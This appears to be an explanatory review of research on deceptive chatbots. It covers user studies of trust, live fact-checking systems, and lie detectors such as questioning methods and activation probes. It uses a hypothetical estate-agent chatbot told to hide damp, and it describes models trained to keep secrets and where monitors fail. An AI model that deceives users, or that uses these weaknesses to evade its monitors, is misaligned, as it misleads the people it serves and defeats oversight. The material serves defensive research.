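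Suppose a participant is 90% sure of each of their answers, and thinks there is a 10% chance that the advisor is always wrong and a 90% chance that it is always right. If the advisor disputes an answer, the participant's estimate of the chance that it is always wrong should rise to 50%. If the advisor then agrees with another answer, the estimate should fall back to 10%. After two disputes and two agreements, a perfectly rational participant would still put the chance at 10%, so only the quality of the advisor's arguments could have revealed that it was misleading them.

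Jones and colleagues deliberately balanced the questions to remove this source of information. Outside the laboratory, people's confident beliefs are probably right more than half the time, so a chatbot that keeps disputing them would arouse more suspicion. The experiment therefore probably understates how well people can judge an assistant on subjects they know. It may be a fair guide to how well they can judge one on subjects they don't know, which they are most likely to ask about.

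### Looking for the liar

In *RogueAI* (Candussio, Ballarin and colleagues, 2026), players who knew that exactly one of two chatbots had permission to lie identified it in 56.6% of 415 games, slightly better than the 50% expected from guessing. They were playing a detective game at an Italian science festival, where they could ask each chatbot up to four questions about an invented crime, such as an offensive email sent from the festival's account. Players who used all their questions did no better, and those who accused a chatbot directly were right only 50.6% of the time.

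The deceptive chatbot hedged in 30% of its replies, compared with 17% for the honest one, and asked the player questions three times as often. A simple statistical model using these and two other features of style identified the deceptive chatbot in 75.6% of games.

Candussio and colleagues emphasise that players failed to use an available signal, but the statistical model learned what to look for from hundreds of games for which it had the answers, while most players presumably saw only a game or two. Half of Jones and colleagues' participants also lacked this kind of feedback. The signs the model learned may be of little use elsewhere, because an honest chatbot that is unsure about the damp should hedge too.

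People who aren't looking for deception may report even less of it. In *AI Watchdog* (2026), 80% of participants never flagged a manipulative reply, although they could do so with one click.

### Who checks

A listener who can't spot a false claim by reading it can still look it up. Liao and Sundar, in *Chat but Verify* (2026), studied how a chatbot's style affects trust and whether an easy way to check answers helps. They told 477 people that they were testing a new AI health assistant. Each person sent it one question from a prepared list and received a false answer, written in either a more conversational or a less conversational style. One answer claimed that ginger can treat cancer more effectively than chemotherapy. Some participants had no way of checking the answer, and some saw only a small icon warning that it might be wrong. Others had a button that checked the answer against evidence,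 and some of them had to click it before continuing, while for the rest it was optional.

In *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*, a university news report on the study, McVerry (2026) writes that people found the more conversational chatbot more credible, even when its claims were absurd. Nearly half of those who could choose to check the claims did so. Trust fell only among people who clicked the icon to check, so the icon alone was not enough to lower it.

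People who chose to click may have been more suspicious already, so the group that had to click gives a fairer test of what checking does. Because every answer was false, the experiment can't show whether the button helped people tell true answers from false ones. A button that made people doubt true answers just as much would have produced the same fall in trust. Probably fewer than half of people would check in ordinary use, where checking takes more than one click.

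Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, recorded which web pages 199 people visited while answering six factual questions with a chatbot's help. The chatbot was wrong half the time, and people could search the web using a button on each page. Eighty-two people consulted ordinary websites for every question, and 63 never did. People who trusted chatbots more were less likely to check. Whether an answer was right or wrong had no detectable effect on whether people checked it, so the false answers weren't making them suspicious.

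Visiting more websites didn't make people more accurate either, perhaps partly because the researchers chose questions on which sources conflict. People who consulted other AI tools were more accurate, and Yazan and colleagues recommend doing so. But these people did no better on the questions where they used such tools more than usual, so they may have been better at answering questions to begin with.

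All of these participants had agreed to install software that tracked their browsing, and most people who started the survey dropped out at that point. Surveys suggest that checking is less common in everyday life. The Decoder reports that only 4% of respondents to a Reuters Institute survey in 27 markets always or often click through from chatbots to original sources, compared with 19% for search engines. The 4% figure is low partly because many respondents don't use chatbots for news. *Unreliable AI answers are ‘good enough’ for most users of platforms* (Reeves, 2026) describes a British study for a publishers' association in which one in four ChatGPT users said they click through to links.

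### Why false answers arouse so little suspicion

The style of the answers is part of the explanation. Liao and Sundar found that a conversational style weakens what they call the negative machine heuristic, people's assumption that machines are mechanical and lack human judgement. Sundar adds that a chatbot's answer seems tailored because it addresses the exact question asked.

Yazan and colleagues gave some participants a warm chatbot that used emojis and opened with "Amazing question!". The warmth didn't change how often people checked, but they agreed with the warm chatbot's wrong answers more often than with a neutral chatbot's. Only seven of the 199 mentioned its warmth when they explained how they had decided what to trust. In Jones and colleagues' conversations, advisors that began with flattery were more likely to persuade the participant, even after accounting for how the participant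 had opened the conversation. The researchers didn't assign flattery at random, though, so it may not have caused the difference.

Lower suspicion matters because checking takes time or money. Suppose a damp survey costs £300 and would save the buyer £6,000 if the chatbot's answer is false. The survey is worth buying if the buyer thinks the chance of a false answer is above 5%. A buyer who puts the chance at 10% will order it. If a friendly and detailed answer lowers that estimate to 2%, the same buyer will reasonably skip the survey, even though the damp is still there.

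The buyer would revise that estimate after catching the chatbot in a few false statements, but a false answer looks much like a true one. Its consequences may appear months later and have several possible causes. Damp in the first winter, for instance, could come from a new leak. Jones and colleagues make the same point about financial, dietary and career advice, where feedback is slow and ambiguous. Without feedback, trust is also unlikely to fall from its high starting level. When GPT-5 disagreed with participants in the first conversation of the fourth experiment, it changed their minds 83% of the time, compared with 50% for human advisors.

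### Are people simply gullible?

People may not be this easy to fool, since they have always had to deal with salesmen and liars and tend to be suspicious of machines. Pew Research Center (2026) found that Americans are "deeply skeptical of AI", although about half of US adults now use chatbots.

Jones and colleagues' results partly support this objection. In the third experiment, some participants received only a line stating which answer was correct, with no argument. On the fifth question, 17% of them switched answers, compared with 42% of those who had a conversation, so people don't accept whatever a machine tells them. Across the experiments, participants who were right also resisted false arguments more when they were surer, giving in about 82% of the time when they were 50% sure and about 60% of the time when they were 90% sure. Those who enjoy thinking hard about problems resisted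 somewhat better, but those who considered themselves experts in the subject did not.

People can even learn which advisors are unreliable without feedback, if the errors are obvious enough. Jones and colleagues cite an experiment from 2000 in which people dated historical events after an advisor suggested a year. An advisor who dates the US constitution to 1450 is plainly unreliable. It is harder to notice the error when a chatbot says a damp flat is dry, because the answer is ordinary and the chatbot can give reasons for it.

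General scepticism does little to help listeners tell which answers are wrong. In Yazan and colleagues' study, people who thought a question was too hard for the chatbot rejected more of its wrong answers but also more of its right ones, and were slightly less accurate overall.

So people seem to lack information about errors more than the willingness to use it, and a checker could supply that information. But a warning that the chatbot has been wrong before might not be enough for a buyer who has no idea whether the flat is damp. In the first experiment, most of the unsure participants still took their advisor's advice after learning that it had just been wrong four times out of four. That buyer probably needs to be told what is wrong with the chatbot's answer about the damp.

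## Checking claims while the conversation runs

A checker has to find the answer about damp among everything else the chatbot says, compare it with evidence, and explain what is wrong with it before the buyer makes an offer. Most current checkers follow roughly the same six steps.

### From a reply to a verdict

Suppose the buyer asks about the flat's condition. The chatbot replies that it is a lovely, bright home, that the survey in March found no damp, that they treated the walls last year, and that the seller has put in a new boiler and new windows. In fact, the survey found damp in the back bedroom.

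The checker first splits the reply into sentences and picks out the ones that evidence could confirm or refute, dropping the opinion that the home is lovely. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) presents Claimify, a system that prepares claims for checking in this way. In a test on 396 answers from Microsoft's Copilot chatbot, Claimify's labels for whether a sentence contained a factual claim matched those of human annotators 92% of the time. It captured 88% of the individual checkable details, so about one in eight would never have reached the fact-checking stage.

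Next, the checker rewrites each claim so that it makes sense on its own, because a search engine doesn't have access to the conversation. It changes "The survey found no damp" to "the March survey of the flat at 12 Mill Lane found no damp", and splits the sentence about the boiler and windows into two claims. Leaving out context can change the verdict. Metropolitansky and Larson give the example of a podcast guest who supports government regulation of electric vehicles. If the extracted claim is only that he supports government regulations, a search might find him opposing the regulation of AI and lead the checker to call the claim false. Restoring all the missing context to Claimify's claims changed the verdict for about 12% of them, and the three other methods they tested did no better.

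The sentence about the walls is harder, because it doesn't specify who treated which walls, or for what. If readers would probably disagree about what a sentence means, Claimify discards it. This prevents the checker from refuting something the chatbot never said, but it also lets a deceptive speaker escape checking by being vague.

The fourth step is to retrieve evidence, from the web or from a fixed set of documents, and the fifth is to reach a verdict. Many checkers choose between "supported", "contradicted" and "not covered". They need "not covered" because a survey that doesn't mention the boiler gives no reason to think the claim about the boiler is false.

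*CLAIMGATE* (Forcha, Kaje Kusumadhara and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that listens to speech and checks claims about traffic law or allergies. A small language model restates the claim as a plain rule, chooses one of five retrieved rules, quotes its deciding words, and judges whether the claim matches the rule. Ordinary code then converts that judgement into a verdict. When the researchers asked the same model for a verdict directly, its accuracy on 141 legal claims hardly changed, but its serious errors (calling a true claim false or a false claim true) rose from 5 to 13. Many of the extra errors involved negations, such as a claim that a driver doesn't need to do something.

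Finally, the checker decides whether to interrupt, flag the claim or do nothing. In our example, it should flag the claim about the survey. If the chatbot had mentioned only the boiler and windows, the checker would have had nothing to flag.

Researchers developed these steps over several years. ClaimBuster (2017) picked out the statements in political debates that were worth checking. DialFact (2022) provided about 22,000 claims from conversations, paired with evidence from Wikipedia, for testing each step on dialogue. FActScore (2023) broke a model's text into small facts and calculated the share that a trusted source supported. SAFE (2024) used a language model to search the web for evidence about each fact.

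### How accurate the verdicts are

*ClaimCheck* (Putta, Devasier and Li, 2025) reports that a small model that searches the live web reached 76.4% accuracy on a standard set of real-world claims. Accuracy alone doesn't show whether a checker tends to miss false claims or to flag true ones.

Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *EAVer*, measured how often checkers accept unsupported claims in long chatbot replies as supported. On replies labelled by people, SAFE accepted 66% of the unsupported claims, FActScore 47%, and the researchers' own system, EAVer, 36%. Claude Opus 4.8 accepted 42% without searching, but 69% on a second set of replies. An unsupported claim isn't necessarily false, but these checkers accept so many that a buyer shouldn't take the absence of a flag as confirmation.

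CLAIMGATE is more cautious. It gave the right verdict on 80.1% of the 141 legal claims. Of the 59 false claims, it caught 39, abstained on 16 and called 4 true. It also called one of the 66 true claims false, which brought its serious errors to 5. Without the retrieved rules, the model made 20 serious errors. On 148 allergy claims, the full system was right 87.8% of the time and again made 5 serious errors.

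Forcha and colleagues wrote the test claims themselves, and real speech is messier. In live sessions, the transcription software produced "drink white driving", and the checker reached opposite verdicts on two occasions when someone gave a speed limit of 70 in kilometres per hour instead of miles per hour. The system must also recognise when nobody has made a relevant claim. The first version of the claim detector responded to 77% of the passages in a laboratory meeting that had nothing to do with traffic. Training it on everyday conversation as well reduced this to 8.7%.

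*When Misinformation Speaks and Converses* (2026) describes further problems with checking podcasts and live audio. A claim may stretch over several turns or depend on a phrase such as "earlier in the show", and speakers sometimes correct themselves on air. A checker that judges one sentence at a time can get all of these cases wrong.

### How long a check takes

Checking every claim in a chatbot's reply separately is slow. In *VeriFastScore* (2025), Rajendhran, Zadeh and colleagues describe a typical reply of 14 sentences and 23 claims. An earlier checker, VeriScore, takes about 100 seconds to check it, using 14 model calls to extract the claims, 23 web searches and 23 more model calls to judge them. Their faster version searches once per sentence and judges all the claims together. It takes about 23 seconds by their timings, or roughly 4.5 times as fast, although they report a speed-up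 of 6.6 times.

Much of the delay comes from doing the checks one after another. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) timed VeriScore at 235 seconds per reply when the checks ran in sequence and 11 seconds when they ran in parallel. Running them in parallel doesn't reduce the number of searches or their cost, however. Zheng and colleagues found that SAFE made 107 searches per reply on average. EAVer made about three, because it groups related claims, reuses evidence and searches only when its confidence is low.

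A checker can be almost instantaneous if it doesn't look for evidence. *Leveraging LLM Parametric Knowledge for Fact Checking without Retrieval* (2026) reports times of about 0.02 seconds per claim for methods that use only what a model learned in training. These methods might catch a wrong date for a famous battle, but they can't check a claim about the condition of a particular bedroom, because no model has learned that in training.

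For speech, Forcha and colleagues report a median delay of 1.86 seconds on an ordinary desktop computer with a consumer graphics card. The delay is counted from the end of a passage, which the system marks only after a 3.5-second pause or once the passage reaches 35 words. Someone who makes a false claim and then stops talking will wait more than five seconds for the verdict. If they keep talking at 150 words a minute, a passage lasts 14 seconds, so the verdict on a claim at its beginning could take about 15 seconds.

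In *Full-Duplex Speech Models Take the Floor When Asked, Not When Needed* (2026), Peng, Nuchged and colleagues found that voice models that can listen and speak at the same time rarely speak up about false claims. They played 40 monologues to models from five families, changing one sentence each time. A false statement made the models hardly any more likely to speak than a neutral one did. Telling two of the models to interrupt if the speaker said anything wrong made little difference. Even when the researchers left ten seconds of silence after the false statement, only 14 to 15% of those two models' replies challenged it.

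Commercial voice services also tend to respond too late. In *LibriSpeech-Real-QA* (2026), such services were told to respond as soon as a particular event occurred in speech, and they were several seconds late on average. In *InteractionBench* (2026), no voice system corrected a grammatical error in the time allowed. A live checker therefore probably needs a separate component that decides when to speak.

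*Factually* (Gupta, Wu and colleagues, 2025) presents a smartwatch prototype that alerts its wearer to doubtful claims by vibrating instead of speaking, and shows an explanation on their phone. The ten people who saw it liked how unobtrusive it was, but the paper reports no figures for its accuracy or delay.

### Holding a reply back or marking it afterwards

A checker can hold each reply until it has finished checking it, or let the reply through and mark any doubtful claims afterwards. Holding replies keeps false claims from the buyer but makes every reply slower. *Hallucination-Resistant, Domain-Specific Research Assistant with Self-Evaluation and Vector-Grounded Retrieval* (2025) describes an assistant that assesses its own confidence and, if necessary, searches for evidence before answering. Its answers contradicted the reference answer 3% of the time, compared with 20% for an ordinary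 GPT model. They took 55 seconds on average, which may be acceptable for a research question but not in a conversation about a flat.

Marking claims after the reply appears lets the buyer start reading immediately. *Verify as You Go* (2026) presents a browser extension that takes 8 to 17 seconds to check a claim in the background. A reply of 225 words takes nearly a minute to read at 240 words a minute, so a 17-second check would finish before the buyer was a third of the way through. Marks would often appear before the buyer reached the claims. With speech, the listener hears each claim as soon as the chatbot makes it, before a check can finish. How much a late mark helps then depends on how listeners respond to warnings.

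The choice also affects what the buyer learns about the chatbot. If the checker quietly removes the false claim about damp, the buyer may go on trusting a chatbot that tried to mislead them, whereas a mark would expose the attempt. This information could be valuable, because Jones and colleagues found that people without feedback were no warier of an advisor that had always been wrong. Marking also lets the buyer question the checker when it wrongly flags a true claim, which they couldn't do if the claim were removed before they saw it.

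Holding back also requires the estate agent's cooperation, whereas a buyer can have claims marked without it by installing a browser extension.

Other methods check a reply as the model generates it. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025) looks for invented names, dates and similar details one word at a time, because a checker that judges whole claims has to wait for the sentence to end. The system can stop the answer if the risk of error is too high. This wouldn't catch a false claim such as "the survey found no damp", which contains no invented name or date.

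Skipping unnecessary checks reduces the work in either approach. *vLLM Semantic Router* (2026) describes a system that first classifies requests by whether they need fact-checking, and 40 to 60% do not. It then marks the doubtful parts of the remaining answers. A chatbot for home buyers could hold back only the claims that would be expensive to get wrong, such as those about damp, and mark the rest afterwards.

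### Most flags can be wrong even if the checker is good

How much a buyer should trust a flag depends on the checker's accuracy and on how often the chatbot makes false claims. Suppose a chatbot makes 40 claims, 4 of them false, and the checker is right 87.5% of the time about both true and false claims. On average, it correctly flags 3.5 false claims (4 × 0.875) and wrongly flags 4.5 true ones (36 × 0.125), so more than half of its flags are wrong. If 20 of the 40 claims are false, the same checker produces 17.5 correct flags and 2.5 wrong ones, so seven out of eight flags are right.

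A checker can reduce wrong flags by abstaining when it is unsure. The table compares this checker with one that has CLAIMGATE's error rates on legal claims. The second checker catches 39 of every 59 false claims and wrongly flags one of every 66 true ones.

| False claims among 40 | Checker right 87.5% of the time: correct and wrong flags | Cautious checker: correct and wrong flags |
|---|---|---|
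| 1 | 0.9 and 4.9 | 0.7 and 0.6 |
| 4 | 3.5 and 4.5 | 2.6 and 0.5 |
| 20 | 17.5 and 2.5 | 13.2 and 0.3 |

With four false claims, the cautious checker misses about one more falsehood than the other checker but makes four fewer wrong flags. The reduction in wrong flags is uncertain because the cautious checker's error rate comes from only 66 true claims, one of which it wrongly flagged. If its true error rate were 8%, which is compatible with that result, it would make about three wrong flags instead of 0.5.

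The first row is the most relevant to the flat. A chatbot that lies only about damp makes one false claim and 39 true ones. Only about 15% of the first checker's flags would be right, and a buyer who looked into a few of them might reasonably start ignoring them all. Checking only claims about the building's condition would help, because the lie would make up a larger share of the claims checked.

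An unflagged claim is more likely to be true when the speaker is mostly honest. If 4 of the 40 claims are false, about 98% of the claims the first checker doesn't flag are true. If 20 are false, the share drops to 87.5%.

### Jarvis, a checker that joins the meeting

Few studies have tested a complete checker in live conversation. *Jarvis* (Oh, Hiraki and colleagues, 2026) presents one that joins a spoken meeting as an extra participant. The group shares a document with it beforehand, and it speaks up when someone misstates a fact from the document or when nobody can answer a question that the document settles.

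After each turn, a language model called the monitor compares the discussion with the document. It looks for false statements, missing facts, and claims that someone wrongly attributes to the document. If it finds one, it names the point at issue and gives the numbers of up to three relevant sentences.

At the same time, a self-repair check looks for signs that the participants have already solved an earlier problem. The model may flag the problem as solved, but the system closes it only if ordinary code confirms that someone stated the right answer within the last three turns. Mentioning the topic again or admitting to forgetting the answer doesn't count.

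A gate with fixed rules then determines whether Jarvis may speak. Normally, Jarvis can speak only if the monitor has detected the same problem twice and the group has not resolved it. This gives people a chance to correct themselves and keeps a single monitor error from causing an interruption.

If the gate opens, the model writes an answer based on the relevant sentences and cites them by number. A correction is limited to 25 words. Code looks up the cited sentences in the document, and if it finds no valid one, Jarvis stays silent. Otherwise Jarvis waits for about two seconds of silence, then gives the correction and names the page. It can also raise a virtual hand and wait for permission, or show the cited passage on screen. If someone starts talking over it, it stops within about half a second.

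Oh and colleagues first tested Jarvis on artificial conversations about 180 research papers, with 24 planted events per paper. When a false statement went uncorrected, Jarvis intervened in 77% of 720 cases, and 95% of these interventions were at least partly correct. It intervened on 91% of 1,800 unanswered questions. When the participants corrected themselves, it stayed silent after the correction in 97% of 720 cases; the researchers counted earlier interruptions separately. Without the gate's waiting period and the self-repair check, Jarvis interrupted in 80% of cases before the participants could correct themselves.

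Jarvis missed 166 false statements. Of these, 117 attributed a fact from a different paper to the one under discussion, and the other 49 altered a number. The monitor can catch an altered number by comparing it with the right one, but to catch a misattributed fact it has to recognise that the document doesn't contain it.

In 44 of the misses, the gate waited for a second detection that never came. This would be a bigger problem with a deceptive chatbot. In the artificial conversations, the other speaker accepted each uncorrected false statement and carried it into the next two turns, which gave the monitor more chances to detect it. A buyer who is told that a flat is dry might instead move on to another subject, such as parking. A chatbot told to hide the damp is also unlikely to correct itself, so there is less reason to wait. A checker for such a chatbot should probably act on the first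 detection, even though it would then interrupt wrongly more often.

For the live study, 23 people discussed one of two papers in 14 Zoom sessions. A member of the research team led each session and made false statements from a prepared list. The participants knew there would be errors, but not which ones. They made 32 errors of their own.

| Problem | Cases | Jarvis responded | A person corrected or answered it first | Unresolved |
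|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted error | 84 | 52 | 10 | 22 |
| Participants' own error | 32 | 19 | 4 | 9 |
| Question or missing fact | 107 | 84 | 5 | 18 |

Jarvis responded to 62% of the planted errors and 59% of the natural errors, which participants made on their own. Oh and colleagues also report that 74% and 72% of these errors were resolved, but those figures include the ones that people corrected themselves. The similar results for planted and natural errors are encouraging, since the leader could have phrased the planted ones in ways that made them easy to detect. However, there were only 32 natural errors, and the participants were all discussing a paper they had just read.

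Jarvis prepared 164 interventions, of which 148 were correct, 15 were partly correct and one was wrong. In 85% of cases, it decided to intervene within two turns of the problem. It delivered only 134 of the 164, so some of the responses in the table never reached the group. Newer interventions replaced some, and others expired because nobody gave Jarvis permission to speak within 60 seconds.

Asking for permission also caused delays. The median wait was 6.5 seconds, but a tenth of the waits exceeded 50 seconds, and in ten cases someone else supplied the right fact in the meantime. Even so, ten participants preferred Jarvis to raise its hand, five preferred it to speak directly and eight said it depended on the situation. One participant found it "a little embarrassing" to be corrected repeatedly in front of others. A buyer talking privately to a chatbot would have less reason to feel embarrassed,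 because the checker would be correcting the chatbot.

### Why a shared document helps

Jarvis can fit the whole document into its model's input, so it doesn't need to search for evidence. CLAIMGATE has to search 5,742 subsections of state law, and it failed to find the relevant rule for 16% of the claims that had one. Most of these failures would not have caused a serious error, since CLAIMGATE often abstains when it lacks the relevant rule, but they left the claims unchecked.

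A shared document also provides a fixed standard for what counts as correct. If a paper reports 40 participants, a statement that it reports 60 is wrong. Web pages, by contrast, may contradict each other or be out of date. In *FineVerify* (2026), GPT-5-mini selected the right answer 99.2% of the time when the evidence came from a fixed collection and 89.0% when it had to search the live web. The two tests used different questions, so the source of the evidence may not explain the whole gap.

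The checker can also ignore anything the document doesn't cover, which narrows its task. People can verify its work by turning to the cited page, which is much quicker than assessing a list of search results.

Most conversations with chatbots have no document to check claims against, but the sale of a flat often has a survey. A checker with a copy could find the page about the back bedroom and show it to the buyer. The checker would need to get the survey from the surveyor or another independent source, because a version doctored by the estate agent would lead it to confirm the chatbot's false answer and cite a page in support.

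### Correcting messages between AI agents

When the listener is another AI agent, a checker can intercept a false message before it does harm. In *Goal-Aware Identification and Rectification of Misinformation in Multi-Agent Systems* (2025), Li, Mi and colleagues tested this on teams of agents that divided 108 tasks and exchanged messages. They planted false arguments in one agent's instructions, in the tools it used or in a database shared by the team. In their first tests, this reduced the share of tasks completed successfully from 87% to 68%. A language model also rated how closely the final answer matched the aim of the false information, on a scale from 0 to 10. The average rose from 1.3 to 4.7.

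Their defence, ARGUS, assigns a correcting agent to some of the channels between agents. At first it chooses channels that lie on many of the shortest routes through the team, since a false claim is likely to spread through them. The correcting agent checks each sentence of a message against its own knowledge and writes a persuasive correction if they conflict. It also infers what the false information is meant to achieve. In the next round, ARGUS moves to channels whose messages closely match that aim, while still taking account of each channel's position and traffic.

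Across four models and three kinds of attack, ARGUS lowered the average rating from about 4.7 to 3.4. This matches the 28% reduction in the abstract, although the introduction gives 38%. The share of successful tasks rose from about 71% to 78%, so the abstract's 10.33% improvement appears to be relative, not a gain in percentage points. The teams still did considerably worse than without an attack.

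Finding the false messages seems to have been harder than knowing the truth. When the attack came through an agent's instructions, the average rating was 4.9 without a defence and 3.5 with ARGUS. Giving the correcting agent the true facts lowered the rating only slightly further, to 3.3. Preventing ARGUS from moving between channels raised it to 4.5, which removed most of the benefit.

Li and colleagues define misinformation as content that contradicts what a language model already knows, so the correcting agent usually had the knowledge it needed. This may be why the true facts added so little. If a buyer's AI agent were negotiating with the estate agent's chatbot, a correcting agent would not already know about the damp in the bedroom and would need the survey to refute the claim that the flat is dry. The correcting agent would also have to read the chatbot's arguments, which could persuade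 it to abandon a correct verdict.

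## Detecting that the speaker is deceiving

A checker without the survey can't determine whether the bedroom is damp, but it may still be able to detect whether the chatbot is lying about the damp. The checker can question the chatbot further, work out what the chatbot's side gains if the buyer believes the claim, or read the activations of the chatbot's underlying model.

### Questions after a suspected lie

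Cross-examination catches human liars because a false story is hard to keep consistent. Shanahan and colleagues' test with two differently informed buyers works the same way, but the tester has to know which subject to ask about. Pacchiardi, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *How to Catch an AI Liar*, found that even questions unrelated to the lie can reveal it.

"How to Catch an AI Liar" counts an answer as a lie if it is wrong and the model answers the same question correctly under an ordinary prompt. After a suspected lie, the paper's detector asks 48 fixed yes/no questions. Twenty-four relate to lying, such as whether it sometimes feels good to lie, 10 are factual, such as whether Venezuela is in Asia, and 14 are ambiguous or meaningless. The detector resets the conversation to the same point after each question so that the answers don't influence one another. Logistic regression, a simple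 statistical model, then turns the 48 answers into a probability that the earlier statement was a lie. Its training data came from 1,792 answers by OpenAI's GPT-3.5, half of them lies that the model had been instructed to tell.

Most studies of lie detectors report the AUC (area under the curve), which is the probability that the detector gives a randomly chosen lie a higher score than a randomly chosen honest answer. A perfect detector has an AUC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. A detector with an AUC below 0.5 tends to score honest answers higher than lies.

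The questioning detector's AUC was above 0.99 on topics absent from its training. It was 0.98 when the model was told to lie about only one topic, which is encouraging for detecting a chatbot that lies to a buyer only about damp. But the AUC fell to 0.76 in the scenarios closest to the estate agent's chatbot, which were role-plays where the model had a reason to lie but no instruction to, such as selling a phone with a poor battery.

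Nobody fully understands why the method works. The detector's score correlates strongly (0.84 or higher) with how likely the model is to lie in its next answers, so it seems to pick up a general readiness to lie. One of Pacchiardi and colleagues' examples of this must have a labelling error, because the instruction that the detector rated as riskier led to lies 1% of the time, while the other led to lies 28% of the time.

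If the detector does measure readiness to lie, it should ignore sincere errors. When the researchers replaced an honest model's correct answers with wrong ones, the detector still rated lying as unlikely, so it would presumably not flag a chatbot that unknowingly repeats a faulty survey. But it also flagged models too early, when they had been instructed to lie but hadn't yet done so. A chatbot told to hide the damp might therefore trigger it while truthfully describing the parking.

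### The same questions put to newer models

Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, tested several detectors, including this one, on open models with between 2 billion and about a trillion parameters. They prompted each model to answer trivia questions honestly or to lie for a variety of reasons. They report balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers cleared. Guessing would score 50%. The unrelated-questions detector typically scored about 81%, and more capable models were somewhat easier to catch. They trained a new version of the detector for every model, so this doesn't show that one version works on all of them.

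They then trained 13 models to keep secrets. One model believes that its user is a woman. When asked to translate "I went to the bakery" into French, it uses the feminine form of the verb, and its written reasoning attributes this to the user's sex. When the user asks whether it knows their sex, it says no. These models are a better test than most because their written reasoning is evidence that they don't believe their own denials.

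On the secret-keeping models, the unrelated questions did no better than guessing (50%), which is worse than the 0.98 for lies about a single topic would suggest. Training wasn't the main cause, because the questions did about as badly (51%) on an ordinary model whose prompt told it to keep the same secret about the user's sex. If a model keeps one secret and is otherwise honest, its answers to unrelated questions may reveal little about whether it is deceiving. The estate agent's chatbot might well be such a model.

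### Offers that are too good to be true

In *Should I Trust You?*, Wongkamjan, Wang and colleagues (2025) look for deception in what the speaker proposes. Their detector reads messages between Diplomacy players and uses CICERO's function for estimating how well a player will do given everybody's moves.

A program first translates a message into a formal proposal, consisting of the moves the sender asks for and the moves the sender promises in return. Let *r* and *s* be what the recipient and the sender would otherwise do, and *r*′ and *s*′ what the message proposes that they do. *V* is the value of an outcome to the recipient and *W* its value to the sender. The detector then computes three numbers:

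- Bait = *V*(*r*′, *s*′) − *V*(*r*, *s*′), the recipient's gain from agreeing if the sender keeps the promise.
- Switch = *V*(*r*′, *s*′) − *V*(*r*′, *s*), the recipient's loss if they agree and the sender breaks it.
- Edge = *W*(*r*′, *s*) − *W*(*r*, *s*), the sender's gain from breaking the promise to someone who agreed, compared with someone who didn't.

Suppose the chatbot asks the buyer to skip the survey and promises that the seller will treat any damp. If the seller keeps the promise, the buyer gains £10,000 without a survey and £6,000 with one. The £4,000 difference is the bait, which makes the offer attractive. If the buyer skips the survey and the seller does nothing, the buyer loses £8,000 instead of gaining £10,000. The £18,000 difference is the switch, which makes the offer dangerous to accept. A seller who does nothing makes £15,000 from a buyer who skipped the survey and £5,000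 from one who didn't. The £10,000 difference is the edge, which makes the promise profitable to break.

A small neural network combines the three numbers with a numerical summary of the message's wording and decides whether to flag it. The researchers tested it on 1,000 messages from games between people, 80 of which the senders had labelled as lies. It flagged 20 messages and was right about 19 of them, so its precision (the share of flags that are correct) was 95% and its recall (the share of lies it catches) was 24%. Wongkamjan and colleagues write that they wanted high recall, to make players stop and think, but their detector has high precision and low recall. A small Llama model that judged the same messages, with a description of the board and CICERO's predicted moves, caught 55% of the lies, but it flagged nearly half of all messages, and fewer than one in ten of its flags were correct.

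In a larger collection of games that included CICERO as a player, human reviewers compared promises with the moves that followed and confirmed 73% of the detector's flags, which is still good but well below 95%.

The detector missed 61 lies in the first test, and 41 of them contained no proposal that the program could translate. A player can deceive without proposing anything, by feigning friendship or withholding information, and so can a chatbot that doesn't mention the damp. The three numbers also measure the incentive to deceive more than deceit itself. The one honest message that the detector flagged came from a player who could have gained by betraying an ally but didn't.

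CICERO could learn what each position in Diplomacy is worth because the game has fixed rules and a clear winner. Nobody has equivalent values for house sales, but a rough estimate needs little information. Anyone can see who profits if a buyer skips the survey, so a checker could treat a request to skip it as a reason to look for evidence.

### Training a probe

The remaining method reads the speaker's activations. A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and passes each one through a stack of layers. At every layer, the token has an activation, a list of often several thousand numbers. A linear probe multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a score between 0 and 1:

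*p* = σ(**w** · **h** + *b*), where σ(*z*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*))

Here **h** is the activation, and training sets the weights **w** and the constant *b*. For example, an activation with only two numbers, 2 and 1, weights 1.5 and −1, and constant −1 gives a total of 1 and a score of about 0.73.

The probe's weights depend on its training examples. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes how Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues made theirs for *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (2025). They presented each statement as the model's own answer twice, once after an instruction to pretend to be honest and once after an instruction to pretend to be deceptive. They discarded the last five tokens, so a statement about the blue whale breaks off before it says whether the whale is the largest or the smallest mammal. The two versions then differ only in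 the instruction, and the probe learns to tell which instruction the model received. To judge a new answer, the probe averages its scores over the answer's tokens.

Despite its simple training, the original probe worked well on kinds of deception it had not seen. Natarajan and colleagues report that it had AUCs above 0.96 on models that concealed insider trading or deliberately did badly on tests.

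### From a score to an alarm

A live checker needs a threshold score above which it warns the buyer. The usual method is to score many ordinary, honest answers and set the threshold so that only 1% of them exceed it, which gives a false positive rate of 1%.

A probe's measured detection rate can depend heavily on how its threshold is set. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported that their probe detected at least 96% of lies at a false positive rate of 1%. When Cooney and colleagues repeated the work, they found that the published code had set the threshold using the scores of individual tokens, although the probe classifies each answer by its average token score. With the threshold set on averages, the probe detected 73.2% of the lies in a role-playing test. At these rates, in 1,000 answers containing ten lies, it would detect about seven of the lies and wrongly flag about ten honest answers.

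A high AUC can hide poor detection at low false positive rates. *AgentDecept* (2026) tested probes on AI agents that use software tools under pressure. Its probe for false statements had an AUC of 0.979, but it detected 56.8% of cases when the threshold was set for a 2% false positive rate on neutral turns, and only 18.9% at 1%. The AUC averages over all possible thresholds, including many that would produce too many false alarms to be usable.

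A threshold set on one kind of conversation may also fail on another. On Cooney and colleagues' secret-keeping models, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' probe had an AUC of 0.75 but a balanced accuracy of only 52%. It still usually scored lies higher than honest answers, but the threshold had been based on ordinary answers and was wrong for these models. An estate agent's chatbot would need its own threshold, and setting it properly requires examples of that chatbot being honest.

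### Scoring each token as it appears

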